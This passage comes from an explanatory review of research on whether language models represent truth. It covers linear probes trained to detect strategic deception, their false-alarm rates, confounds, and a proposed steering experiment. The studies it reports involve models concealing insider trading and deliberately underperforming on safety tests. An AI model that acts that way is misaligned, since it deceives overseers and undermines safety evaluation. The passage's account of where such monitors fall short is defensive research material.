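Together, these results make it hard to argue that models make no use of the information about truth that probes can read from them. They don't support the stronger claim that each model has a single truth direction that both the probe and the model use. They also come from fairly small open models, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest current systems.

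### Probes for deception

A probe for truth isn't enough to detect lies, because a false statement may be an honest mistake and a deceptive answer can be literally true but misleading. Researchers who want to detect deception therefore often train probes on the model's own honest and deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They took some training examples from instructions to be honest or dishonest, and others from simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

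The probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one with a probability between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

A calculation supports their caution. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, it would flag 95 deceptive ones and about 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable if another system can check every warning, but not if a warning triggers a serious action.

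Success in new scenarios is good evidence that the probe learned more than the wording of its training examples. It is less clear that the probe learned to detect deception, because scenarios that lead a model to deceive often also contain talk of secrecy, rules or punishment. Garg found a comparable problem in published probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations to reveal those attributes, so classifiers using only the wording reached 92–98% accuracy, compared with 94–98% for the probes.

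Researchers could apply the same check to deception. A stricter test would compare identical responses in matched contexts, such as a model writing "The safety test passed" after reading either a report that it passed or a report that it failed. The probe would then have to respond to the conflict between what the model read and what it wrote. Some tests should express that conflict in a new way, because a probe could otherwise learn to detect the word "failed".

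### The verdict on truth

There is good evidence that a network's activations carry information about whether simple factual statements are true. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements classify statements on new topics with up to 99% accuracy, where the wording alone predicts truth no better than chance. The evidence is weaker for disputed or complicated statements, and it doesn't fully separate truth from what people generally accept as true.

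The evidence for Use is moderate. Edits along truth directions change models' answers, but many directions that help a probe have little effect on the output, and the effect may depend on the task. Misrepresentation remains mostly untested. If pushing an activation towards "true" makes a model answer "true", that doesn't show that its earlier wrong answer came from a mistaken belief, since the edit might have changed the answer directly.

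That possibility is the claim's main weakness. When a model honestly judges statements, the truth of a statement and the answer the model is about to give almost always match, so a direction that encodes the answer could pass most of the tests above. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a belief should affect honest and deceptive models differently, which suggests a way to separate the two.

Suppose a researcher gives the model a false statement and asks it to answer either honestly or with a lie. The honest answer is "false" and the lie is "true". The researcher then changes the activation towards "true" without changing the instruction:

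| What the direction encodes | Honest answer after the edit | Lie after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | "True" | "False" |
| The answer the model is about to give | "True" | "True" |

Only the lying condition distinguishes the two explanations. If the edit changed the lie from "true" to "false", it would have changed something the model uses to construct a lie, as we would expect if it edited a representation of truth. The researcher should repeat the experiment with true statements and with answers such as "yes" and "no", so that the result doesn't depend on a tendency to produce the word "true". If the edit also changed answers to related questions, such as which country Paris is in, that would be even better evidence that it had changed what the model treats as true.
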